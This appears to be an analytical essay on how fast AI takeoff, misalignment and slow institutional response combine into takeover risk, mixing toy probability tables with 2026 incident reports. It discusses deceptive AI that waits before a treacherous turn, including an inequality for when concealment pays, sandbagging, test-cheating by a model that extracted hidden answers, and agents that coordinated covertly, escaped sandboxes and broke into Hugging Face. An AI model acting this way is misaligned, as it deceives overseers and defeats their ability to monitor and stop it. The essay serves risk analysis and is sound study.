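Carlsmith also finds it somewhat reassuring that poor evaluation slows capabilities research. Developers will want to solve problems such as reward hacking for commercial reasons, and their solutions may help with alignment. But a flawed safety case could do far more harm than a failed training run. Even with excellent automated researchers, he thinks people may need to restrain capabilities to have enough time.

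### How much the link between speed and misalignment weakens

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to become able to run alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities experiments, because the two require similar skills. He expects conceptual research, which for him includes choosing what to measure, to be harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. If he is right, agents may be able to improve almost any alignment score before people know which scores to improve.

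To see how this would affect the link between F and M, suppose a system can become misaligned through either of two independent kinds of failure, those that benchmarks detect and those they miss. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Situation | Measured failures | Unmeasured failures | P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Fast takeoff, no automated alignment research | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
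| Fast takeoff, alignment keeps up on both kinds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Fast takeoff, alignment keeps up on measured failures only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Fast takeoff, same but unmeasured failures get worse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

If alignment research keeps up on both measured and unmeasured failures, a fast takeoff is no more likely than a slow one to produce a misaligned system. The Anthropic study's results are closer to the case where it keeps up only on measured failures. In that case, a fast takeoff still raises the probability of misalignment substantially, by 0.16 instead of 0.28.

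Unmeasured failures could get worse if agents optimise a flawed measure. Cotton-Barratt warns that pursuing the best available metrics might produce less aligned systems than following developers' best judgement about how to train them. For example, a model trained to behave well in tests might learn to recognise tests. If unmeasured failures did get worse in this way, automated alignment research would lower P(M) only from 0.64 to 0.60. The rate of measured failures is 0.2 in all three cases where agents help with alignment, so a developer looking only at benchmark scores could not tell them apart.

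## How takeoff speed affects warning and institutional response

If a misaligned system passes its benchmarks and a developer puts it to work, people can still stop it, provided that someone notices what it is doing and acts in time. A fast takeoff (F) makes such a response more likely to fail (R), because each step of it takes time:

- Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution: people work out which system is responsible and why.
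- Decision: someone with the authority to act chooses what to do.
- Execution: people carry out the decision wherever the system is running.

The steps can overlap, and people sometimes skip one. For example, a company can remove an intruder from its network without knowing who it is, but the intruder can then try elsewhere.

Suppose detection takes 5 days, attribution 5, decision 20 and execution 30, for a total of 60 days. If the first clear sign of danger comes a year before the deadline at the present pace of progress, people have ten months to spare. At ten times that pace, the sign comes 36.5 days before the deadline, and the response is too late. Even instant detection and attribution would not be enough, since decision and execution alone take 50 days.

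### Fewer warnings and less time after each

A fast takeoff may also bring fewer warning shots. Some failures appear only after a system has been in use for a while, so a faster takeoff leaves less time for them to happen. Others appear as soon as systems reach a certain capability level, and a faster takeoff brings just as many of these, but in a shorter period.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show the difference for a dangerous period that would last 24 months at the present pace, with one warning every four months on average. A warning is usable if it leaves enough time for the whole response. At ten times the present pace, the period lasts 2.4 months, so a response that takes two months can succeed only if the warning comes in the first 0.4 months.

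| Situation | Warnings | Usable, if response takes two months | Usable, if response takes half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Ten times the pace, warnings depend on time in use | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten times the pace, warnings depend on capability | 6 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

If warnings appear when systems reach a certain level of capability, responding more quickly offsets most of the effect of a faster takeoff. If they appear only after systems have been in use for some time, even institutions that respond quickly will usually have no warning to act on in a fast takeoff, and developers would have to provoke failures in tests instead of waiting for them.

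### Whether a gradual takeoff would bring warnings

A misaligned system might show no sign of misalignment before it can take over. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2020 post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that this could happen even in a slow takeoff. He expects advanced AI systems to be much alike, because copying a trained model costs far less than training another and rivals will imitate whatever worked. Such systems would probably share the same alignment flaws. If the first advanced system is deceptive, behaving well only until it can safely pursue other goals, and its developers miss this in training, similar systems would be deceptive too. Hubinger thinks they could coordinate and turn on people all at once, in which case the first visible failure might be irreversible.

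A critic replied that this argument assumes a discontinuity, in which AI systems collectively go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. If their abilities grew gradually, some systems should try too early and get caught. On this view, an absence of warning shots would probably mean that capability had jumped.

Hubinger answered that he was relying on coordination rather than a jump. A deceptive system has a reason to act early, even at poor odds, if it might lose its chance by waiting. For example, developers may be about to replace it with a system that has different goals. If the replacement has the same goals, the system can wait.

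Another participant defended Hubinger by distinguishing between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually, but if deception and judgement mature first, no system will attempt a takeover until it is likely to win. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough, so the captain may get no warning even though the crew did not change suddenly.

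The critic accepted this for attempts to take over the world but had smaller failures in mind, such as an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People often deceive one another without waiting until they can take over the world. Assuming that there is no discontinuity and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI could do the damage in question, the critic roughly estimated a 90% chance of a warning on the scale of an ordinary crime, 60% for one that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. Hubinger's defender doubted that the smaller warnings would make institutions much more careful.

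The mutiny example shows that warnings can be absent without a discontinuity, but not that this is likely, because the AI systems would also need compatible long-term goals that make waiting worthwhile. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is closer to what the critic expected. One model drove most of the attack, and its copies coordinated readily, as Hubinger might have predicted, but they did not wait. OpenAI attributes the attack to the agents' attempts to solve their evaluation tasks, which gave them something to gain immediately. A system with longer-term goals might have given no such warning.

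Shared flaws of this kind would make a failed response likely at any speed, which would weaken the link between F and R but raise the total risk. Suppose that when warnings occur, the response to a misaligned system fails 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 40% in a slow one, and that without warnings it fails 90% of the time at either speed. If there is a 30% chance of no warnings, the overall failure rates are 83% and 55%, and the gap narrows from 40 percentage points to 28. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if developers train many specialised models in different ways, any one of them can produce a warning about the rest.

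### How long detection and response took in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. These dates do not show how the delay divides between noticing the access, understanding it and deciding to report it, or whether the agent was active throughout.

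The Hugging Face case is much better documented. OpenAI's technical report traces it to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Such notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline, repaired it and let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and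 13 July.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It used a Chinese open-weight model to help. The Record reports that Hugging Face had also tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but safety filters meant to prevent misuse blocked this defensive work.

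When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's responders to stop the evaluation, which they began doing about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of one of the machines beneath their sandbox.

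OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, after each company had held part of the evidence for days. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own records. It corrected its account of a third party's role only on 30 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

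The table shows how much progress, measured in time at today's pace, would happen during each delay if progress were ten times faster and the delays stayed the same length.

| Delay | Length | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens Medicare files to Australian government hearing of it | 84 days | 2.3 years |
| First alert about the evaluation to its final stop (27 June to 19 July) | 22 days | 7 months |
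| Start of Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI identifying its agents (11 to 20 July) | 9 days | 3 months |
| Identification to OpenAI halting all training and use of the main model (20 to 25 July) | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Second alert to responders starting to stop the evaluation (19 July) | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

At ten times the present pace, task horizons would double about nine times in 84 days, and about once in the nine days OpenAI took to identify its agents.

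### What these delays suggest about a takeover

The main problem in the Hugging Face case was how OpenAI responded to the evidence it had. It received an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board. Leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this, even while repairing the damage in early July. Better detection alone would have achieved little if the people who received the alert still let the run continue.

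The case also shows that carrying out a shutdown can take days even under favourable conditions. OpenAI ran the agents on infrastructure it controlled and needed nobody's permission to stop them. It had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another copy still running on 29 July. If a system had copied itself to computers in several countries, people would have to find the copies and then persuade or compel whoever hosts them to act.

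In other respects the incident is a poor model of a takeover. The agents wanted to do well in an evaluation and had no evident plan to stay in control afterwards. A system with such a plan would have more reason to hide, which could make detection much slower. But staff and governments would probably act more urgently if they believed a takeover was under way.

Two cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and averages from known incidents may be too low because they leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Little independent evidence exists about OpenAI's response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the week when the company found and stopped the agents.

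### Preparing the response in advance

Institutions can respond faster by preparing in advance, and which delays this shortens depends on what they prepare. Chan and colleagues argue that because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges.

Auditors embedded in a company could speed up detection and attribution, since they would see internal systems as well as released ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that rules applying only at a model's release miss the risks of automated research. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for embedded auditors.

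People can decide faster how to respond if they have agreed in advance on what should trigger a response. OpenAI is now drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If a rule had required staff to stop any run with such coordination, they would have stopped this one on 27 June.

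People can stop a system faster if they have already built and tested the means to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. OpenAI is developing tools to halt whole classes of evaluation across the company. It is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if on-call staff do not respond to an alert within a short time.

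In the 60-day example, suppose preparation cuts detection to 1 day, attribution to 3, decision to 1 and execution to 5. The response then takes 10 days, which fits easily into the 36.5 days available at ten times the present pace. Preparation raises the speed at which the response fails from about six times the present pace to about 36 times. It therefore weakens the link from F to R over a wide range of speeds, though the response would still fail in a fast enough takeoff.

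Limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period allow more time for a response without making the response itself faster. They could also help when triggers fail, because they slow growth even if nobody has recognised a particular danger.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made this estimate when it already understood the incident, so the estimate doesn't show whether the monitor and the triggers would catch a different kind of failure.

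Good triggers are hard to write. *Comprehension Audits* quotes a researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, who says that as a red line becomes more concrete, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". For example, staff can check whether agents have contacted one another, but a dangerous system may never do so. A trigger such as "AI research has become dangerously fast" is closer to the real concern, but companies and governments could argue for weeks about whether it had been met. Broad triggers would also produce false alarms, and people who have stopped many harmless runs may start to look for exceptions. Chan and colleagues add that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favours.

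### When failures come to seem normal

A slow takeoff gives people more warnings, but they may get used to them. The critic in Hubinger's discussion counted some early AI failures as warning shots, and said people had reacted with little more than "well of course that happened". One of these failures was a game-playing AI that circled to collect points instead of finishing a boat race.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI over a few weeks. By the time of the alert on 27 June, agents had been leaving one another notes for over a month, and the message board may have seemed odd but familiar. Each new step was only somewhat worse than the last. The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, and staff who saw one piece of it may never have known about the others.

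Gradual change could prevent a response. Suppose a government acts only when an incident is at least five times as bad as the worst one it has already tolerated. If each incident is twice as bad as the last, the government never acts, even though the sixth is 32 times as bad as the first. A faster takeoff might skip some of these steps and produce a tenfold jump, which would prompt the government to act.

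This is a good reason to doubt that a slow takeoff guarantees a good response, but it only weakly supports preferring a fast one. In the 60-day example, even if a shock made people decide instantly, the other steps would still take 40 days, and only 36.5 are available. A slow takeoff also gives people more chances to stop ignoring failures. For instance, people did not treat the Hugging Face break-in as normal, and OpenAI later paused some training and shelved a planned release.

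Triggers can help with this problem too, if people set them early and compare each incident with that fixed standard rather than with the previous incident. This protection lasts only as long as they don't raise the threshold when a new model crosses it.

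## How misaligned behaviour can hide a capability jump

A rule that restricts AI systems above some level of ability works only if people know when a system has reached it. Misalignment (M) can make this hard to tell. If a misaligned system's abilities are hard to measure, or its goals are hard to see, people may start to respond too late, which makes a failed response (R) more likely. This can happen even if misalignment doesn't make capabilities grow faster, and so doesn't make a fast takeoff (F) more likely.

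### Real and perceived jumps

A capability jump is real if AI systems become much more capable in a short time, and only perceived if they improved gradually but people found out all at once.

Suppose task horizons start at 8 hours and double every three months, reaching 128 hours after a year. If the tests are reliable only up to 16 hours, a chart of the results climbs to 16 hours in the first three months and then stays flat for nine. When evaluators then add longer tasks, the chart jumps eightfold, although the systems have improved at a steady rate. Anyone who waited for the chart to move before responding has lost nine months, much as they would have in a fast takeoff.

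The resemblance is incomplete. Better tests would have given people those nine months of warning, but no test can detect growth that has not happened yet. Developers also had time for their usual correction cycles, though they may have used it to correct the wrong failures.

Company secrecy can also make capabilities appear to jump, even without misalignment. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some of the evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos,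 with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' scores alone, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

Two years of progress in one year falls well short of a fast takeoff, but outsiders learned of the acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published this judgement 113 days after that date. Outsiders also cannot check most of the judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment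 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes how a system could look safest just before it becomes dangerous. He imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so they release it, with disastrous results.

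In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but acts on its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. The safety record that reassured everyone was accurate, but it covered only accidents caused by weak systems' bad judgement. More intelligence corrects bad judgement, but a strong system with the wrong goal does harm by achieving that goal.

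The turn can happen because an AI planned from the start to behave well until it was strong, or because an AI with no such plan discovers a new way to achieve its goal. Bostrom's example of the second is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful and making money, with no plot for anyone to find, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

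A treacherous turn is a jump in how a system behaves, and it can happen even if the system shows its full ability in every test and conceals only its goals. In that case, people would know how powerful it was but misjudge the danger. If it also performed below its ability, they would underestimate its power too, and the turn would look like a sudden jump in capability.

### What concealment requires

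For a system to conceal its goals or abilities deliberately, four conditions have to hold together:

- Its goal extends beyond the test. A model that cares only about its score has no reason to accept a low one.
- It can tell when people are testing it. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
- It has a reason to wait. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry on Bostrom's idea, points out that a weak agent gains more from cooperating than from force, and cannot stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals.
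- It is skilled enough to succeed, over many tests and in ordinary work as well.

A simple inequality shows when waiting pays. Let *p* be the probability that the system gets what it wants by acting now, *q* the probability that it would succeed later, and *s* the probability that it will still exist with the same goal when that time comes. If a failed attempt costs it nothing beyond the lost chance, it does better to wait when

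s × q > p

If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.6, waiting is the better choice whenever *s* is above about 0.03, so even a system that probably won't last that long should wait. If *p* is 0.3, with the same *q*, *s* has to be above 0.5. Weak systems therefore have a stronger reason to wait, provided that they estimate these probabilities correctly, which the weakest may not do.

As systems become more capable, they probably get better at recognising tests and at concealment, but they have less reason to wait once they could succeed by acting now. Whether a system's goal extends beyond the test depends on the goals it learned in training. The four conditions are therefore not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities could give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of concealment, for the same reason that multiplying P(F), P(M) and P(R) can go wrong.

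### How concealment makes a response less likely to succeed

Concealment and a fast takeoff both reduce the time available for a response. Suppose, as before, that the first clear sign of danger would normally come a year before the deadline, and that a response takes 60 days, or 10 with good preparation. If a misaligned system hides that sign for eleven months, only about a month remains to respond.

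| Situation | Notice | 60-day response | 10-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace, sign visible | 365 days | In time | In time |
| Present pace, sign hidden | 30 days | Too late | In time |
| Ten times the pace, sign visible | 36.5 days | Too late | In time |
| Ten times the pace, sign hidden | 3 days | Too late | Too late |

Concealment at the present pace does slightly more damage than a tenfold speed-up without concealment. Preparation can make up for either alone but not for both together, which is a reason to estimate P(R|F,M) directly instead of combining separate guesses about speed and misalignment.

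Misleadingly low scores are also worse than missing ones. When tests run out of hard tasks, evaluators know they can no longer measure the system's ability, and they can extrapolate or allow for the worst. When a system deliberately performs below its ability, its score looks normal, so they have no reason to do either. Researchers' unnoticed mistakes can also produce misleadingly low scores, but these mistakes are less likely than deception to persist in the tests that matter most to a response.

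Because misaligned systems can hide their capabilities, slow measured progress is also less reassuring than slow actual progress. In worked example 1, the probability of fast takeoff was 0.3, and that of fast takeoff with misalignment was 0.18. Suppose misaligned systems make a fast takeoff look slow 30% of the time, and aligned systems never do. If tests then show slow progress, there is still about a 7% chance that a fast takeoff is under way (0.054 / 0.754), and in every such case the system is misaligned.

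### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A measurement from June 2026 shows how misbehaviour can obscure a model's ability without any attempt to hide it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, on the software tasks METR uses to estimate task horizons. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

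METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also worked out what the horizon would be under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. When a model cheats, evaluators do not find out whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

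The highest estimate of Sol's horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every three months, that gap equals nearly 14 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that on the standard scoring, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. On the most generous scoring, its horizon would have been far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

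Other sources of error distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects every model alike leaves the trend intact, but cheating can distort it because some models cheat much more than others.

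METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable for an ordinary release, but an evaluator cannot use the trend to rule out a jump, because a jump is a departure from the trend.

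The cheating was a way to score higher, so none of this shows a model hiding its ability. METR was uncertain because it had to decide how much credit to give the cheating. The case supports a weaker version of the link from M to visibility, in which unwanted behaviour widens the range of plausible estimates.

METR found the openness of the misbehaviour reassuring. If OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A drop in recorded misbehaviour could mean better alignment or better evasion, and METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems. Such access currently depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked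 out. Should they be?* (2026)

One reason to discount the reassurance is that, the day after METR published its summary, OpenAI staff let the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in continue despite an alert.

Measurements can also make AI look more capable than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task horizons on real work inside OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A sudden rise in performance on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how close AI is to running research by itself.

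### Why concealment might fail

Weaker systems might try first and get caught. The inequality above gives a weak system a strong reason to wait, but one that misjudges its chances will act too soon, and its failure would be a warning shot. The first sign of deliberate concealment is therefore fairly unlikely to come from a system nobody could stop, unless flaws shared across systems led them all to wait. This argument is less useful for finding out how capable a particular later system is. It also does not apply to Bostrom's sponsor example, in which the weaker versions have no plan to reveal.

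Developers also have commercial reasons to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46% since March. A company that depends on agents this heavily will investigate if a new model disappoints. However, uneven results are normal. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so a weakness in one area may not look suspicious.

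The commercial incentive is strongest for skills that companies can check and either sell or use, and weaker for dangerous skills and work that is hard to grade. Even determined testers can establish only the minimum a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the institute believes that the models it tested can probably do more than its results show, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A developer that discovers a model's full ability also doesn't have to tell anyone else.

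Comparing rival systems is another way to detect concealment. If several companies train models with similar methods and computing power, and one model scores far below the others, people have reason to examine it more closely. It would then be hard for a model to keep hiding any ability that an honest rival had already displayed.

This comparison can reveal hidden ability only up to the level of the best honest rival, so it works well when companies are close together. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. At the present pace, that is about one doubling of the task horizon, so a rival's results are a good guide to what the leader's system can do. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster while its rivals stay at the old pace, it gains about ten doublings in the next three months, and the rivals' results are little help in judging a system whose horizon may be a thousand times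 longer than before.

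## Dependences that lower the joint probability

Hidden misbehaviour leaves people less time to respond, but visible misbehaviour may prompt them to slow AI development. In that case misalignment (M) makes a fast takeoff (F) less likely. This can weaken a positive dependence between M and F or reverse it. In worked example 1, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.45 if the system is misaligned and 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 if it is aligned. A slowdown that lowered the first figure to 0.35 would weaken the dependence, and one that lowered it below 0.2 would reverse it.

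### Slowing down after visible misbehaviour

Developers slowed down several times in 2026 after their systems misbehaved. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Its reasons were the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, so misalignment was only part of the cause.

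In the same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards,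 but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised.

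These decisions show that visible misalignment can slow a leading developer even when rivals are close, but the slowdowns were short and partial. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause. By November OpenAI had two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

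Competitors also carried on during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into it, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies had presumably trained these models earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of how much training went on during the pause. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

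By a rough calculation, pauses and monitoring on this scale would do little to slow a fast takeoff. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If a developer stopped all work for 25 days in every six months, it would progress about 14% more slowly. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which at worst would make that work a sixth slower. Together, these would reduce a tenfold speed-up to about sevenfold.

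Developers might slow down more after a worse incident, but they can only react to misalignment they notice. Suppose that in worked example 1 people notice half of all misaligned systems, and that noticing prevents 60% of the fast takeoffs those noticed systems would have had. P(F,M) then falls from 0.18 to 0.126, and P(F|M) from 0.45 to 0.315. The dependence weakens but stays positive, because P(F|M) is still higher than 0.2, the probability of a fast takeoff when the system is aligned. If P(R|F,M) stays at 0.8, the joint probability falls from 0.144 to 0.101.

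That probably overstates the benefit. In 71% of the misaligned takeoffs that remain fast, nobody has noticed the misalignment, up from half, so the response is more likely to fail. The takeoffs that developers slowed can also end badly. If their systems stay misaligned and the response fails 40% of the time, as it does for other slow takeoffs in the example, total risk falls only from 0.232 to 0.210. It would fall further if developers used the delay for repairs. OpenAI says it moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first, which suggests it used some of the delay for repairs.

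### More developers who each have to succeed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared takeoff speeds in 2014 and judged a slow takeoff better overall. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know much more about the kind of AI they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, and might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Both effects lower P(M|not F), so they strengthen the positive link between speed and misalignment.

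A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is more likely to lead to a multipolar world, in which many people or organisations hold powerful AI, but they are not sure whether that is good overall.

If the dangerous stretch again lasts 24 months at the present pace, a leader and a rival three months behind are in it at the same time for 21 months. If the leader moves at ten times that pace and the rival does not speed up, the leader gets through it in 2.4 months, before the rival enters it. A three-month gap is realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

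If several developers reach dangerous capabilities, each has to align its system. In worked example 1, the probability of misalignment in a slow takeoff is about 31%. If that applies to each developer and failures are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 52% with two developers and 67% with three. Three developers in a slow takeoff would therefore be more likely to produce a misaligned system than a single developer in a fast one, where the probability is 60%.

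That would reverse the link between F and M by raising P(M|not F), which would make the slow alternative worse. P(M|F) would stay the same, so the fast takeover scenario would be no less likely.

How much the risk rises with several developers depends on what the other systems do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a multipolar world is less sensitive to any single failure, including a treacherous turn, and would probably keep something closer to the existing balance of power. With three developers and a response that fails 40% of the time, the risk from slow takeoffs is 0.7 × 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.188, compared with 0.088 in the original example. If aligned systems help contain the misaligned one and halve the failure rate, the risk falls to 0.094, close to the original figure. However, aligned systems might not be available, because developers who copy one another's methods tend to fail together.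 This makes it less likely that at least one of them fails but more likely that all do.

Coordination also gets harder with more developers. If each party keeps a safety agreement with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two parties both keep it 81% of the time, but six all keep it only 53% of the time. McAleese expects more developers to worsen the race, and adds that small laboratories may be unable to afford safety teams and are less visible to regulators. These effects raise both P(R|M, not F) and P(M|not F).

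The design of AI could also push speed and misalignment in opposite directions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design, but for the same reason it might be less able to redesign itself quickly. Opaque designs would then make M more likely and F less likely, so a fast takeoff would be some evidence that the system was understandable. This effect looks weak for present systems. People understand little of what happens inside large neural networks, yet AI already does much of the engineering that improves them, because that work consists of changing the code, data and training, which does not require understanding the network's internals.

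### Trading speed against start date

Holding AI back now could make a later takeoff faster. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, which McAleese calls a hardware overhang. Lermen's projection implies that AI's computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, developers would have about ten times as much after a two-year halt as when they stopped. They could put it to use within months, so progress that would have taken two years might arrive almost at once.

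A late start would also leave more time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* observes that longer timelines let people gather more resources and improve their strategic understanding before the critical period. The start date could therefore be a common cause that makes F more likely and M less likely, as in this illustration:

| Start of takeoff | P(F) | P(M) | P(F,M) |
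|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Average, if equally likely | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.125 |

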